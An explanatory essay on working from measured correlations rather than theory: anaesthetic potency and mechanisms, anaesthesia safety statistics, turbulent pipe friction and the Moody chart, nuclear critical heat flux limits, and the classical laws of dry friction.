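| Anaesthetic | MAC (atm) | Oil-gas coefficient | Product (atm) |
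|---|---|---|---|
| Halothane | 0.0075 | 224 | 1.68 |
| Enflurane | 0.0163 | 97 | 1.58 |
| Nitrous oxide | 1.04 | 1.4 | 1.46 |
| Desflurane | 0.066 | 19 | 1.25 |
| Isoflurane | 0.0117 | 91 | 1.06 |
| Sevoflurane | 0.018 | 47 | 0.85 |

The products differ by a factor of two, while MAC differs by a factor of about 140. Across a wider set of gases, the relationship holds over a 70,000-fold range of potency, but it is too rough for choosing a dose. Dividing 1.82 by sevoflurane's coefficient gives a MAC of 3.9 percent, more than twice the true value, so anaesthetists rely on the MAC measured for each drug.

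The product measures how much anaesthetic dissolves in oil at the dose that keeps half of patients still. This amount is similar for such different molecules, and nerve cell membranes consist largely of fatty molecules, so pharmacologists long believed that anaesthetics worked by dissolving in the membrane and swelling or softening it. Very high air pressure can reverse anaesthesia, which seemed to fit this explanation because pressure would squeeze the membrane back.

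Chemists later found substances that broke the rule. *Polyhalogenated and perfluorinated compounds that disobey the Meyer-Overton hypothesis* (1994) reports tests of 14 compounds in rats. For nine of them, the pressure needed to anaesthetise the rats multiplied by the compound's solubility in fat was between 3.7 and 24.8 atmospheres, which makes them roughly 2 to 14 times weaker than their solubility predicts. The other five did not anaesthetise the rats, although they dissolved in fat, reached the brain and were given at pressures that should have been high enough. They made the rats excitable and tended to increase the amount of the anaesthetic desflurane needed to keep the animals still.

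Mirror-image molecules are another exception. Isoflurane is a mixture of two such forms, which dissolve equally well in oil. Čižmáriková, Habala and Valentová (2025), in *General Anesthetics*, describe experiments on mollusc nerve cells in which one form was about twice as effective as the other at triggering a potassium current and blocking a receptor for the signalling chemical acetylcholine. If isoflurane worked only by dissolving in fat, the two forms should be equally effective. But *Inhaled Anesthetics* notes that such differences are smaller in living animals than in isolated cells, so the five compounds that failed to anaesthetise rats are stronger evidence against the membrane explanation.

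Ueda and Matsuki (2000) point out in *Centennial for the Meyer-Overton rule* that the rule shows only that anaesthetics act somewhere with physical properties like those of olive oil. That place could be a greasy pocket inside a protein rather than a membrane. Nicholas Franks and William Lieb showed in 1984 that anaesthetics can bind to a purified protein with no membrane present.

### Which proteins matter

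The protein researchers mention most often is the GABA-A receptor, a channel in the membrane of nerve cells. When the signalling chemical GABA binds to it, the channel lets chloride into the cell, which makes the cell less likely to fire. Propofol, etomidate and several inhaled anaesthetics strengthen this effect. Mice with a GABA-A receptor altered to resist isoflurane need more isoflurane before they lose the reflex that turns them upright. *General anesthetic modulation of a pentameric ligand-gated ion channel explored with simulations*, published in May 2026, calls the family of channels that includes this receptor the main target of general anaesthetics.

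Kale, Goldstein and Pandit (2026), in *Are “GABAergic” Agents Really So Selective for GABA?*, dispute the emphasis on one target. They collected 310 laboratory studies and compared the concentrations at which each drug produced half its maximum effect on each protein. For propofol, the textbook GABA drug, this was 5.4 micromoles per litre at the most common GABA-A receptor in the human brain, but only 3.1 at one acetylcholine receptor and 4.2 at a channel called HCN1. Most of the other anaesthetics also affected many proteins at similar concentrations. Etomidate came closest to acting mainly on GABA-A.

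Those figures alone are weak evidence against GABA-A. The gap between 3.1 and 5.4 is small for numbers from different laboratories, and as Kale and colleagues concede, a slight effect on one protein may matter more to the brain than a large effect on another. Their evidence from animals is more persuasive. Mice without HCN1 need 47 percent more propofol to lose consciousness, but they still lose it. Kale and colleagues argue that no single genetic change has abolished an animal's sensitivity to anaesthesia. MK801 selectively blocks the NMDA receptor, ketamine's best-known target, but does not anaesthetise rodents.

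It is also hard to explain how doses of different anaesthetics add up if they all act on a single protein. Halothane and isoflurane interfere with each other at a potassium channel called TASK, but in whole animals their doses simply add. Isoflurane acts strongly on GABA receptors and cyclopropane hardly does, yet half a dose of each together has the effect of a full dose of either. *Conscious active inference II* argues that no known combination of channels explains this pattern either, and proposes that anaesthetics act on microtubules, the protein tubes that stiffen cells from inside. Few researchers accept that theory, but the problem it addresses is real. Effects on several targets could in principle combine to make doses add, but nobody has derived the addition rule from the drugs' known effects on those targets.

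### What happens when a patient loses consciousness

Many researchers now look for an effect on brain circuits that all anaesthetics share, whatever proteins they bind to. In *Three anesthesia drugs all have the same effect in the brain*, Trafton reports that a team at MIT found one for propofol, ketamine and dexmedetomidine. All three upset the balance between stability and excitability, and brain activity became more and more unstable until consciousness disappeared. MIT's *Different anesthetics, same result* describes another study, in which two drugs pushed brain waves in the cortex out of step with each other. In *Brain marker signals when anaesthesia takes hold*, Drew (2026) reports a third study, in which activity in several brain areas became less coordinated as patients about to have surgery lost awareness. Doctors might eventually use this as a warning that someone has had too little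 or too much anaesthetic, but the researchers tested only one drug.

These findings describe what changes as people lose consciousness, but the changes could accompany the loss without causing it. They also do little to settle what consciousness requires. According to *Bridging neural circuits and clinical outcomes*, two rival theories, global neuronal workspace theory and integrated information theory, both predict that anaesthesia stops brain areas from combining information. A breakdown in coordination between those areas is therefore consistent with either theory.

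It is also uncertain how often anaesthetised patients have no experience at all. Kordas (2026), in *Cellular and Microcircuit Mechanisms of Anesthetic Disruption of Conscious-State Organization*, points out that a patient who does not respond and later remembers nothing may still have had experiences. Ketamine in particular can leave a lot of brain activity intact, and people given it may have vivid experiences while cut off from their surroundings. HealthDay's *New study suggests the brain can continue learning* (2026) describes work at Baylor College of Medicine in which the brains of fully anaesthetised patients still told tones apart and recognised parts of speech. The brain can probably do some of this without awareness, so the result does not show that the patients consciously heard anything.

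### The fall in anaesthetic deaths

In 1848 Hannah Greener died within two minutes of the start of an operation under chloroform. The doctor had no monitor except "perhaps a finger on the pulse", according to the newsletter of the Anesthesia Patient Safety Foundation (APSF 1999).

The first large count of such deaths came a century later, when Beecher and Todd (1954), in *A study of the deaths associated with anesthesia and surgery*, reviewed 599,548 anaesthetics given at ten American university hospitals between 1948 and 1952. They attributed one death per 1,560 patients to the anaesthetic and calculated that anaesthesia was killing 2.4 times as many people as polio.

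*Perioperative and Anesthesia-Related Mortality* reports that most studies from the decade or so before 2016 found fewer than 1 anaesthetic death per 10,000, a two- to threefold improvement on the 1980s. The rate can be as low as 1 in 250,000 in healthy patients (*Improving patient safety in anesthesia*, 2008), but this is not comparable with Beecher and Todd's figure, which included very sick patients. Researchers also differ in which deaths they attribute to the anaesthetic rather than to the operation or the illness. These differences in attribution cannot explain the whole fall since 1954, but the exact size of the fall is uncertain.

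The improvement is less clear in poorer countries. *Perioperative and anesthesia-related cardiac arrest and mortality rates in Brazil* found 1.75 anaesthetic deaths per 10,000 before 1990 and 0.67 afterwards, a difference that could be due to chance. At two hospitals in Butembo, in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, 38 of 921 patients died within 24 hours of surgery under general anaesthesia. *General anaesthesia related mortality in a limited resource settings region* counts all 38 deaths as directly or indirectly related to the anaesthetic, though some of these patients must have died of their injuries or illness.

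### Monitoring, drugs and training

Anaesthetists often credit monitoring with making anaesthesia safer. In 1986 Harvard's teaching hospitals published minimum standards that required an anaesthetist or nurse anaesthetist to stay in the room throughout, check blood pressure and heart rate at least every five minutes, and monitor breathing and circulation continuously. Two newer devices could help with this. A pulse oximeter shines light through a finger to estimate how much oxygen the blood is carrying. A carbon dioxide monitor measures the gas in exhaled breath. If there is none, the breathing tube may be in the gullet instead of the windpipe, which can kill within minutes.

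The timing suggests that monitoring devices explain only part of the fall. If death rates in the 1980s were two to three times the recent ones, they were at most about 3 per 10,000, which is no more than half of Beecher and Todd's figure. Much of the improvement therefore seems to have come before the Harvard standards and the widespread use of oximeters in hospitals.

Drugs had improved by then. Halothane and other fluorinated anaesthetics, which do not burn, replaced ether and cyclopropane, which could explode. Because halothane sometimes damaged the liver, drugs that the liver breaks down less later replaced it. *Improving patient safety in anesthesia* also credits better equipment for delivering the gas, practice on simulators, and systems for reporting errors. *Mortality and cardiac arrest rates of emergency surgery* adds antibiotics, blood management and intensive care after the operation.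 Many of these changes overlapped, so death rates alone cannot show how much each contributed.

Moller and colleagues tested pulse oximetry on its own in a randomised trial published in 1993, assigning 20,802 surgical patients in Denmark to monitoring with or without an oximeter. *Pulse oximetry for perioperative monitoring* (Pedersen, Nicholson and colleagues, 2014) reviews the results. Staff diagnosed low blood oxygen in 7.9 percent of patients with an oximeter and 0.4 percent of those without, and gave the oximeter group more oxygen. Yet 10 percent of the oximeter group had complications and 1.1 percent died in hospital, compared with 9.4 percent and 1.0 percent of the other group.

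The trial is good evidence that oximeters do not greatly reduce ordinary complications in well-run hospitals, because it was large enough to detect a fall in their rate from 9.5 to 8 percent. Most of the brief dips in oxygen that the devices revealed were probably harmless.

The study provides very little evidence about deaths caused by anaesthesia. Only seven deaths were possibly due to the anaesthetic, three with an oximeter and four without. Those numbers are compatible with oximeters doing anything from cutting such deaths by about 80 percent to tripling them. At a rate of 1 death per 10,000, researchers would need about 470,000 patients in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting a halving of the death rate. The patients without an oximeter also had attentive, well-trained staff, who may have caught most emergencies in other ways.

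In the trial, 18 percent of the anaesthetists said that an oximeter had helped them avoid a serious event at least once. Reviewers of legal claims over breathing problems judged that better monitoring would have prevented 72 percent of the injuries. Both groups could easily have overestimated the benefit, because the anaesthetists could not know what would have happened without the device and the reviewers knew that the patients had been harmed. But lack of oxygen damages the brain within minutes, and an oximeter can give staff time to act, so the devices have very probably saved some patients. Pedersen and colleagues found no randomised trials published after 2006 and doubt that anyone will run another large one, because many anaesthetists in rich countries now refuse to work without an oximeter.

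## Turbulent flow: design by measured correlations

Unlike anaesthetists, who are unsure what their drugs act on, engineers know the equations for turbulent flow. But they can rarely solve these equations, so they use measured correlations to size water mains, gas pipelines and pumps, and to limit how much power a nuclear reactor may produce.

### Laminar and turbulent flow

In laminar flow, a fluid moves in smooth layers that slide past each other, like honey running off a spoon. In turbulent flow, eddies of many sizes carry fluid across the stream, and the speed at any point keeps fluctuating. The German engineer Gotthilf Hagen showed both in the mid-nineteenth century by adding sawdust to water in a tube. At low pressure the sawdust travelled straight along the tube, and at high pressure it shot from side to side.

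Osborne Reynolds, an engineering professor in Manchester, found in 1883 that the change depends on one combination of quantities, now called the Reynolds number:

Re = ρVD / μ

Here ρ is the fluid's density, V its average speed, D the pipe's diameter and μ the viscosity, the fluid's resistance to shearing. A high Reynolds number means the fluid's momentum easily overcomes the viscous friction that would damp out a disturbance. The units cancel, so two flows of the same shape with the same Reynolds number should behave alike, even if one is air and the other water. In 1911 the engineer Heinrich Blasius showed that friction measurements in air and water pipes agree when their Reynolds numbers match.

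Pipe flow is usually laminar below a Reynolds number of about 2,000 and turbulent above about 4,000, but the boundary isn't sharp. In the 1920s Ludwig Schiller kept the flow laminar up to 9,600 by shaping the pipe's entrance so that the water came in smoothly. Theorists could not derive a threshold. Their calculations indicated that laminar flow in a round pipe should survive small disturbances at any speed.

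### Why averaging leaves too many unknowns

The Navier-Stokes equations describe how a fluid moves. Justin Beroz, who runs an engineering company that specialises in turbulence, describes them as "essentially Newton's second law, applied to a little fluid parcel". For each unit of volume,

density × acceleration = pressure force + viscous force + any outside force

Each of the three directions has one such equation, and a fourth equation requires that fluid is neither created nor destroyed. The four unknowns are the three components of velocity and the pressure. For laminar flow in a pipe, a student can solve these equations on paper.

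An engineer choosing a pump doesn't need to know the path of every eddy, only the average pressure loss. Reynolds therefore split each velocity into an average and a fluctuation and averaged the equations over time. The difficulty is that the acceleration involves velocities multiplied together, and the average of a product is not the product of the averages. If a speed alternates between 1 and 3, its average is 2, but the average of its square is 5 rather than 4. For two velocity components u and v, with averages U and V and fluctuations u′ and v′,

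average of uv = UV + average of u′v′

The extra term represents the momentum that eddies carry across the stream. There are six different terms like it, so the four averaged equations contain ten unknowns. One can derive an equation for the average of u′v′, but it contains averages of three fluctuations multiplied together. The equations for those contain averages of four, and so on, a difficulty known as the closure problem.

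Engineers get around it by assuming a relation between the extra terms and the average flow. In 1925 Ludwig Prandtl, who led fluid research in Göttingen, proposed that near a wall

−(average of u′v′) = (κy)² × (dU/dy)²

where y is the distance from the wall and dU/dy is how fast the average speed rises with that distance. The constant κ is about 0.4, a value that comes from measurements. Modern programs for calculating airflow use more elaborate versions. One of the most common, the k-epsilon model, has five constants that researchers fitted mainly to simple flows, and nothing guarantees that the same values will work for a new shape.

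### The Navier-Stokes proofs of 2026

Mathematicians asked a different question, whether the equations ever allow an initially smooth flow to reach infinite speed at some point. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for an answer.

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presented a proof on 8 September. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reports that 10,000 AI agents worked on it and that Lean, a programming language for checking proofs, confirmed the result. On 11 September, the Clay Mathematics Institute's *Navier-Stokes Announcement* (2026) described the problem as apparently settled and promised an unhurried evaluation for the prize.

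OpenAI's proof used an option in the official problem that allows an outside force to act on the fluid. Howlett explains in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* that most specialists cared more about a fluid with no such force. Three mathematicians soon proved that OpenAI's method could never work without one. Tao (2026) reports in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that Levent Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, with heavy use of AI, used another method to prove in November that the fluid's speed can become infinite even with no outside force. They constructed an approximate solution on a computer and then proved that an exact one lies close to it. They also supplied a Lean version of the proof.

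Neither proof gives engineers a number to design with. Both concern specially constructed flows, while the pressure loss in a water main is an average over ordinary turbulence. A proof that every flow stays smooth would not have helped either, because it would guarantee that a solution exists without calculating it. In *What does OpenAI’s fluid-dynamics breakthrough mean for real-world engineering?*, Kovac asked Beroz how the September proof affects engineering, and Beroz answered "not much". Florian Schaefer of New York University added that the equations were always an approximation, which engineers use only where it describes the physics well enough. Real fluids consist of molecules and never reach infinite speed.

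### From water mains to the Moody chart

In the eighteenth century the English ironmaster John Wilkinson built a water wheel to blow air through about 1,500 metres of iron pipe to a furnace. Too little air came out to move a candle flame. Wilkinson's workers suspected a blockage, so they put a cat into the pipe, and it walked out at the other end. Friction had probably used up most of the pressure, but nobody at the time had a rule for predicting the pressure loss in a long pipe.

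Julius Weisbach, a German engineer, published the formula that engineers still use in 1845:

Δp = f × (L / D) × (ρV² / 2)

Δp is the pressure lost over a length L, and f is the friction factor, a number without units. The French engineer Henry Darcy then measured losses in 100-metre pipes of different materials in Paris and found that old, rough pipes did not fit the existing formulas. Engineers named the equation after both men. Predicting the pressure loss with the equation requires a value for f. Users also have to check which friction factor a table gives, because another common version is a quarter as large, according to the engineering encyclopedia Thermopedia.

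For laminar flow, the Navier-Stokes equations give f = 64/Re exactly. For turbulent flow in smooth pipes, Blasius fitted a formula to hundreds of American measurements:

f = 0.3164 / Re^(1/4)

When a colleague asked how to derive this law from theory, Prandtl replied that whoever managed it would become famous. Blasius's formula works well up to a Reynolds number of about 100,000. *Reconsideration of the friction factor data and equations* (2019) compared the formula with measurements at Reynolds numbers up to about 35 million and found that it underestimated the friction by as much as 42 percent.

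Johann Nikuradse, who worked for Prandtl, tested the effect of roughness by gluing sand grains of known size to the inside of pipes. The grains measured between about 1/1,000 and 1/30 of the pipe's diameter, and the Reynolds numbers went up to a million. At low speeds, turbulent flow had the same friction factor in a rough pipe as in a smooth one. As the speed rose, the friction factor left the smooth-pipe curve, dipped, rose again and then levelled off at a value that depended only on the relative size of the grains.

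Much of this is due to a thin layer next to the wall, where viscosity suppresses the eddies. At low speeds the layer is thick enough to cover the grains. It thins as the speed rises, until the grains stick out into the turbulent flow. Beyond that speed, the pressure loss grows with the square of the speed and viscosity hardly matters.

Commercial pipes have bumps of many sizes. Cyril Colebrook and Cedric White found that the friction factor in such pipes changed gradually, without the dip and rise that Nikuradse had seen. In 1939 Colebrook published an equation that joins the law for smooth pipes to the one for fully rough pipes:

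1/√f = −2 log₁₀ [ (k/D) / 3.7 + 2.51 / (Re √f) ]

where k is the roughness height. When k is zero, only the smooth-pipe term remains. When the Reynolds number is very large, only the roughness term matters. Nobody derived the sum of the two from the physics in between. Because f appears on both sides, engineers have to guess a value, calculate a better one and repeat. In 1944 the American engineer Lewis Moody spared them the trouble by plotting the equation as a chart, which became one of the most widely used diagrams in engineering.

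### A worked example

Suppose water flows at 2 m/s through a steel pipe 0.1 metres in diameter. Its density is 1,000 kg/m³ and its viscosity about 0.001 Pa·s, so

Re = 1,000 × 2 × 0.1 / 0.001 = 200,000

and the flow is turbulent. Handbooks give a roughness of 0.045 mm for new commercial steel, so k/D is 0.00045. Starting from a guess of 0.02, Colebrook's equation settles within a few rounds at f = 0.0186. The pressure loss over 100 metres is then

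Δp = 0.0186 × (100 / 0.1) × (1,000 × 2² / 2) ≈ 37,000 Pa

or 37 kPa, a bit over a third of atmospheric pressure. The pipe carries about 16 litres a second, so overcoming the friction takes roughly 580 watts, plus whatever the pump itself wastes.

The choice of formula matters a great deal:

| Formula used for the same pipe | f | Loss per 100 m |
|---|---|---|
| Laminar flow | 0.0003 | 0.6 kPa |
| Turbulent flow, smooth wall | 0.0156 | 31 kPa |
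| Turbulent flow, fully rough wall | 0.0163 | 33 kPa |
| Colebrook | 0.0186 | 37 kPa |

The laminar formula is the only one derived exactly from the Navier-Stokes equations. It is wrong by a factor of nearly 60 in this pipe because the flow is turbulent.

### How accurate the chart is

The university course notes *Viscous Flow in Ducts* (Stern, 2025) give the Moody chart's accuracy as plus or minus 15 percent over its full range. In the example, that means a pressure loss between about 32 and 43 kPa.

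Most designs can tolerate an error of this size. Stern calculates that, at a fixed flow rate, doubling the diameter of a smooth pipe cuts the turbulent pressure loss by a factor of 27. By the same relation, a pipe 3 percent wider makes up for a friction factor 15 percent too high. Manufacturers sell pipes in much larger size steps, so an engineer who rounds up to the next size has usually covered the error.

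Laboratory data fit Colebrook's equation better than the 15 percent figure suggests. *Reconsideration of the friction factor data and equations* compared the equation with 412 measurements and found no error above 8 percent. But those measurements came from smooth pipes and Nikuradse's sand-coated ones, so they hardly test the equation on the commercial pipes Colebrook designed it for. The equation could not account for some of the field data that the US Bureau of Reclamation collected from large concrete and riveted steel pipes.

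A large part of the uncertainty comes from the roughness. The 0.045 mm in the example is the size of sand grain that would produce the same pressure loss in Nikuradse's experiments, not the measured height of the bumps on the steel. Engineers find it by measuring the loss in a real pipe and working backwards, so they have no roughness value for a new kind of surface until someone runs that test. For concrete, handbooks list values from 0.3 to 3 mm. In a concrete pipe one metre across carrying water at 2 m/s, the predicted loss is about 70 percent higher at the top of that range than at the bottom.

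Researchers have also criticised the shape of the curves between smooth and fully rough flow. The steel pipe in the example lies in this region. The viscous layer at its wall is about 0.05 mm thick, slightly more than the assumed roughness. By Nikuradse's results, the pipe should behave as if smooth and lose 31 kPa, 6 kPa less than Colebrook's equation predicts. Later experiments on honed and commercial steel pipes also found that the Moody chart overestimates the loss in this region. The American Gas Association found that real gas pipelines change from smooth to rough behaviour more abruptly than Colebrook's equation predicts. A group of European gas companies proposed a formula with an extra number, between 1 and 10, that sets how abrupt the change is, but gave no rule for choosing it.

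Moody also drew the chart's curves to a Reynolds number of 100 million, although Nikuradse's rough-pipe tests had stopped at one million, and he didn't explain why the curves should still hold. Large gas pipelines now often operate above 10 million. In *A new friction factor relationship for fully developed pipe flow*, McKeon, Zagarola and Smits (2005) used measurements from Princeton's Superpipe, which reaches 35 million with highly compressed air. They concluded that the constants in Prandtl's smooth-pipe law, which Colebrook's equation includes, are unsuitable for extrapolation to high Reynolds numbers. The resulting errors are small, though. An earlier formula fitted to Superpipe data differs from Prandtl's law by about 5 percent at a Reynolds number of 30 million.

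*Fluid dynamics knowledge base*, by Miller, reports that six turbulence researchers have recommended phasing out the Moody chart. Miller once recommended the chart in a handbook but now considers it badly flawed. Miller also accuses Colebrook of fabricating data. This is one author's reading of a 1937 paper, and the later measurements are evidence against the chart whether or not the accusation is true.

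Overestimating pressure loss is safer than underestimating it, because the pump will be strong enough, but it wastes money and energy. Miller describes a process plant with 50 megawatts of cooling-water pumps where 30 would have been enough. As a result, seawater flowed through the heat exchangers fast enough to wear away the tubes. Miller attributes such oversizing to uncertain data about fluid systems in general. In many plants, bends, valves and junctions cause more of the pressure loss than straight pipe does.

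### How much theory can explain

Theory accounts for the general form of the smooth-pipe law. Consider the region outside the viscous layer but still close to the wall. Suppose that the rate at which the average speed U rises there depends only on the distance from the wall, y, and on the friction velocity u*, a measure of the drag on the wall that has the units of speed. Only one combination of these has the right units:

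dU/dy = u* / (κy)

Adding up these increases from the wall outwards gives the logarithmic law:

U/u* = (1/κ) ln(y u*/ν) + B

where ν is the viscosity divided by the density. Theodore von Kármán and Prandtl reached this law around 1930, and Nikuradse's measurements supported it. The argument does not supply κ or B. Stern uses 0.41 and 5, while Thermopedia has 0.4 and 5.5. Averaging the speed over the whole pipe then gives

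1/√f = 1.99 log₁₀(Re √f) − 1.02

but engineers change the two numbers to 2.0 and 0.8 to match the experiments.

In 2006 Gioia and Chakraborty linked pipe friction to the speeds of eddies of different sizes. In Andrei Kolmogorov's standard 1941 theory of turbulence, an eddy's speed grows with the cube root of its size. Gioia and Chakraborty assumed that the eddies that matter most for friction are about as large as the bumps on the wall. The friction factor should then grow with the cube root of the roughness, a rule that the Swiss engineer Albert Strickler had found from measurements in 1923. If the wall is smooth, the smallest eddies matter most. Their size relative to the pipe shrinks as Re^(−3/4), so the friction factor should shrink as the cube root of that, Re^(−1/4), as in Blasius's formula.

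By this argument, making a wall ten times rougher should multiply the friction factor by 2.15. Nikuradse's law for fully rough pipes gives a fairly close multiple of 1.93 when k/D rises from 0.001 to 0.01. Gioia, Chakraborty and Bombardelli, in *Rough-conduit flows and the existence of fully developed turbulence*, used the same link in reverse to learn about velocity fluctuations from friction measurements. The theory explains the exponents of two separate empirical laws, but it needs fitted constants to produce a friction factor. Its smooth-pipe result also fails at high Reynolds numbers, as Blasius's formula does.

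Direct numerical simulation comes closer to a real derivation. A computer solves the Navier-Stokes equations on a grid fine enough to capture the smallest eddies, so it can calculate the friction factor without a closure assumption or any constants fitted to pipe data. A 2008 simulation used 630 million grid points for a smooth pipe at a Reynolds number of 44,000. The number of points grows roughly as Re^(9/4), so the pipe in the worked example would need about 19 billion. The total work grows roughly as the cube of the Reynolds number, so simulating a gas pipeline at a Reynolds number of 10 million would take more than ten million times as much computing as the 2008 simulation.

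Engineers can already use direct simulation to correct the charts. Miller cites recent simulations of the change from smooth to rough flow that confirm the errors in Moody's curves. But each simulation covers one pipe at one Reynolds number, so an engineer with a different pipe has to run another simulation or fit a correlation to the existing ones.

### Designing by systematic testing

The pressure loss per metre of pipe depends on the fluid's speed, density and viscosity and on the pipe's diameter and roughness. Testing ten values of each in every combination would take 100,000 experiments. Engineers reduce this number by dimensional analysis, which combines the variables into groups whose units cancel. It shows that the friction factor can depend only on the Reynolds number and the relative roughness k/D, so testing ten values of each takes 100 experiments. Dimensional analysis does not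 give the relation between these three numbers, and it works only if the engineer has listed every variable that matters.

The aeronautical engineer and historian Walter Vincenti (1990), in *What Engineers Know and How They Know It*, describes how William Durand and Everett Lesley designed such experiments for aircraft propellers. The theory of the time was too unreliable for choosing a propeller, so in 1916 they began testing model propellers about 0.9 metres across in a wind tunnel at Stanford. The 48 models in their first series combined different blade pitches, widths, outlines and cross-sections. For each model, they measured thrust and power at a range of speeds.

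Vincenti calls this method parameter variation. The experimenter changes the features of a device one at a time, or in planned combinations, and records how it performs. Durand and Lesley plotted their results against a dimensionless ratio, the aircraft's speed divided by the product of the propeller's rotation rate and diameter, so that designers could apply them to full-size propellers and read off the performance of a propeller that lay between two tested ones. In the 1920s they compared their models with full-size propellers in flight, and the results agreed to within about 10 percent. That was close enough to choose between designs, and the flight tests showed designers roughly how much to correct the model results.

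Vincenti argues that engineers use parameter variation to work around the lack of a theory, and that much of their knowledge comes from it. But Durand and Lesley's tests covered only the features they chose to vary. Later propellers had higher tip speeds, at which air compresses and shock waves form, so researchers had to run new tests at those speeds.

Aircraft designers still do much of their work this way. Beroz told Kovac that a new airliner can take a decade and $30 billion to develop, and that roughly half of that time and money goes on building and testing physical prototypes. Beroz's company works on turbulence and has an interest in making existing software look poor. Designers do use simulations with turbulence models to narrow down their options, but they still check the results in wind tunnels and fly full-size prototypes before an aircraft enters service.

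A wind tunnel rarely reproduces every condition of flight at once. In ordinary air, a one-tenth-scale model needs ten times the airspeed to reach the same Reynolds number as the full-size aircraft. For an airliner, that would be far above the speed of sound, making the Mach number (the airspeed divided by the speed of sound) much too high. Engineers can compress or cool the gas to raise the Reynolds number without raising the Mach number, but few tunnels can do so far enough for a large aircraft. Engineers therefore usually match the Mach number and extrapolate the effect of the Reynolds number.

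### Cooling nuclear fuel

In most nuclear power stations, water at high pressure flows past thin metal rods filled with uranium fuel. Small bubbles that form on the rods help carry heat away. The rate at which heat leaves each square metre of a rod's surface is called the heat flux. If it rises too high, the bubbles merge into a film of steam that insulates the rod. The rod's temperature can then jump by hundreds of degrees within seconds, and its metal casing may fail. Engineers call this a boiling crisis, and they call the heat flux at which it starts the critical heat flux.

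The flow through a reactor's fuel bundle is turbulent, part water and part steam, and disturbed by the grids that hold the rods in place. Nobody can derive the bundle's critical heat flux from the basic equations reliably enough for a reactor. Instead, laboratories pump water at reactor pressure through bundles of electrically heated rods and raise the power until a rod suddenly heats up. Engineers then fit a correlation to the results of hundreds or thousands of these tests.

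One well-known correlation is W-3, which L. S. Tong published at Westinghouse in the 1960s. Its stated range covers pressures from about 7 to 16 megapascals and flows from about 1,400 to 6,800 kilograms per square metre per second. The range also limits the heated length, the channel size and the amount of steam in the water.

Operators track the ratio of the critical heat flux predicted by the correlation to the actual heat flux at the worst point in the reactor. At a ratio of 1, the correlation predicts a boiling crisis there. Because the correlation has errors, the minimum allowed ratio must be higher than 1. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's review guidelines call for a 95 percent probability, at 95 percent confidence, that the hottest rod does not reach a boiling crisis in normal operation or in the disturbances expected during a plant's life. The probability accounts for the scatter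 of individual results around the correlation, and the confidence level accounts for the limited number of tests used to estimate that scatter.

If the ratios of measured to predicted critical heat flux follow a bell curve, the limit is

limit = 1 / (m − K s)

where m is the average ratio, s its standard deviation and K a number from statistical tables that shrinks as the number of tests grows. Suppose that the correlation is right on average, so m = 1, and that s = 0.085. With 1,000 tests, K is about 1.73 and the limit is 1.17. With only 20 tests, K is about 2.40 and the limit is 1.26, so the operator would have to run the reactor at lower power. More tests allow a smaller safety margin even if the correlation does not improve.

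The traditional limit for W-3 is 1.30, so the predicted critical heat flux must be at least 30 percent above the actual heat flux. When utilities wanted to use W-3 below its original pressure range, at about 3.4 to 7 megapascals, US regulators accepted a limit of 1.45. The calculation covers only conditions like those in the tests. If a manufacturer changes the spacing grids, it has to test the new bundles, because the scatter from the old tests no longer applies.

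### Two extrapolations that went wrong

Lockheed's C-141, a military transport jet that first flew in 1963, cruised at about three quarters of the speed of sound. When the plane flew near its top speed, the air over the wing exceeded the speed of sound and then slowed abruptly at a shock wave. Engineers measured the pressure along the wing of a model at the right Mach number, but the model's Reynolds number was several times lower than the full-size wing's, which was in the tens of millions.

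In 1966 Donald Loving of NASA compared the tunnel measurements with measurements in flight. At a Mach number of about 0.85, the shock on the real wing was further back than on the model by roughly a fifth of the distance from the wing's front edge to its rear edge. At the model's lower Reynolds number, the layer of slow air next to the wing was thicker relative to the wing and separated more readily, which pushed the shock forward. With the shock further back, the real wing produced more of its lift towards the rear, which changed the load twisting the wing and the aircraft's tendency to pitch its nose down. The engineers knew that the Reynolds number mattered but had no reliable rule for how far the shock would move outside the range they had tested.

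The Space Shuttle's problem had a different cause. On its first return from orbit, in April 1981, the nose tended to pitch up more than expected at very high speed. NASA had predicted that a flap at the rear would need to deflect by about 7 or 8 degrees to keep the vehicle balanced, but it needed about 16. The flap could move to 22.5 degrees, so the crew kept control, but the extra deflection used up more than half of the expected reserve.

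Most of the wind tunnel data came from Mach 8 or below, while the Shuttle entered the atmosphere at about Mach 25. At that speed the air behind the shock wave becomes so hot that its molecules break apart, which slightly changes the pressure along the underside. Air in an ordinary wind tunnel never gets hot enough for this, so testing more shapes or angles there would not have revealed the effect. Later calculations that included this chemistry accounted for much of the error, and NASA corrected its aerodynamic tables with measurements from the flights.

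## Friction and wear: coefficients measured for each pair of materials

Dry friction between two solids follows a simpler law than friction in a pipe, and engineers had that law about 250 years before anyone could explain it. To design a brake, a clutch or a bolted joint, they still have to measure the coefficient of friction for each pair of materials.

### The laws of Leonardo, Amontons and Coulomb

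The friction coefficient μ is the friction force F divided by the load N, the force that presses the surfaces together:

F = μN

If a crate presses on the floor with 100 newtons and the coefficient of friction between them is 0.3, it takes 30 newtons to drag. According to the classical laws, friction is proportional to the load and doesn't depend on the apparent area of contact, so a brick should be as hard to drag on its broad face as on its narrow side.

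Leonardo da Vinci wrote both laws in his notebooks in the 1490s and put the ratio of friction to weight at about a quarter. *Leonardo da Vinci's Friction Experiments* concludes that he probably used rough-cut, unpolished, heavily handled wood. His work had no influence on later research, according to the University of Cambridge, and the French physicist Guillaume Amontons did not know of it when he published the same two laws in 1699. Amontons also thought friction was about a third of the load for iron, copper, lead and wood alike when greased. He was wrong, so coefficients have to be measured for each pair of materials.

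Charles Augustin Coulomb, a French military engineer, did the most thorough early experiments and published them in 1785. Popova and Popov (2015), in *The research works of Coulomb and Amontons and generalized laws of friction*, argue that the textbook law named after Coulomb has little to do with what he found. He treated Amontons' law as a first approximation and measured the departures from it. After two oak surfaces had rested together for a few minutes, the force needed to start them sliding was 35/22 of the force needed to keep them moving. For wood on metal, the starting force kept rising for four or five days of contact. In one series, increasing the load 35-fold nearly halved the coefficient. Friction rose slightly with speed, by the same amount each time the speed was multiplied by a given factor.

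Coulomb summarised such results in formulas with a large constant term and a small correction, each valid over a limited range.

### Where the laws fail

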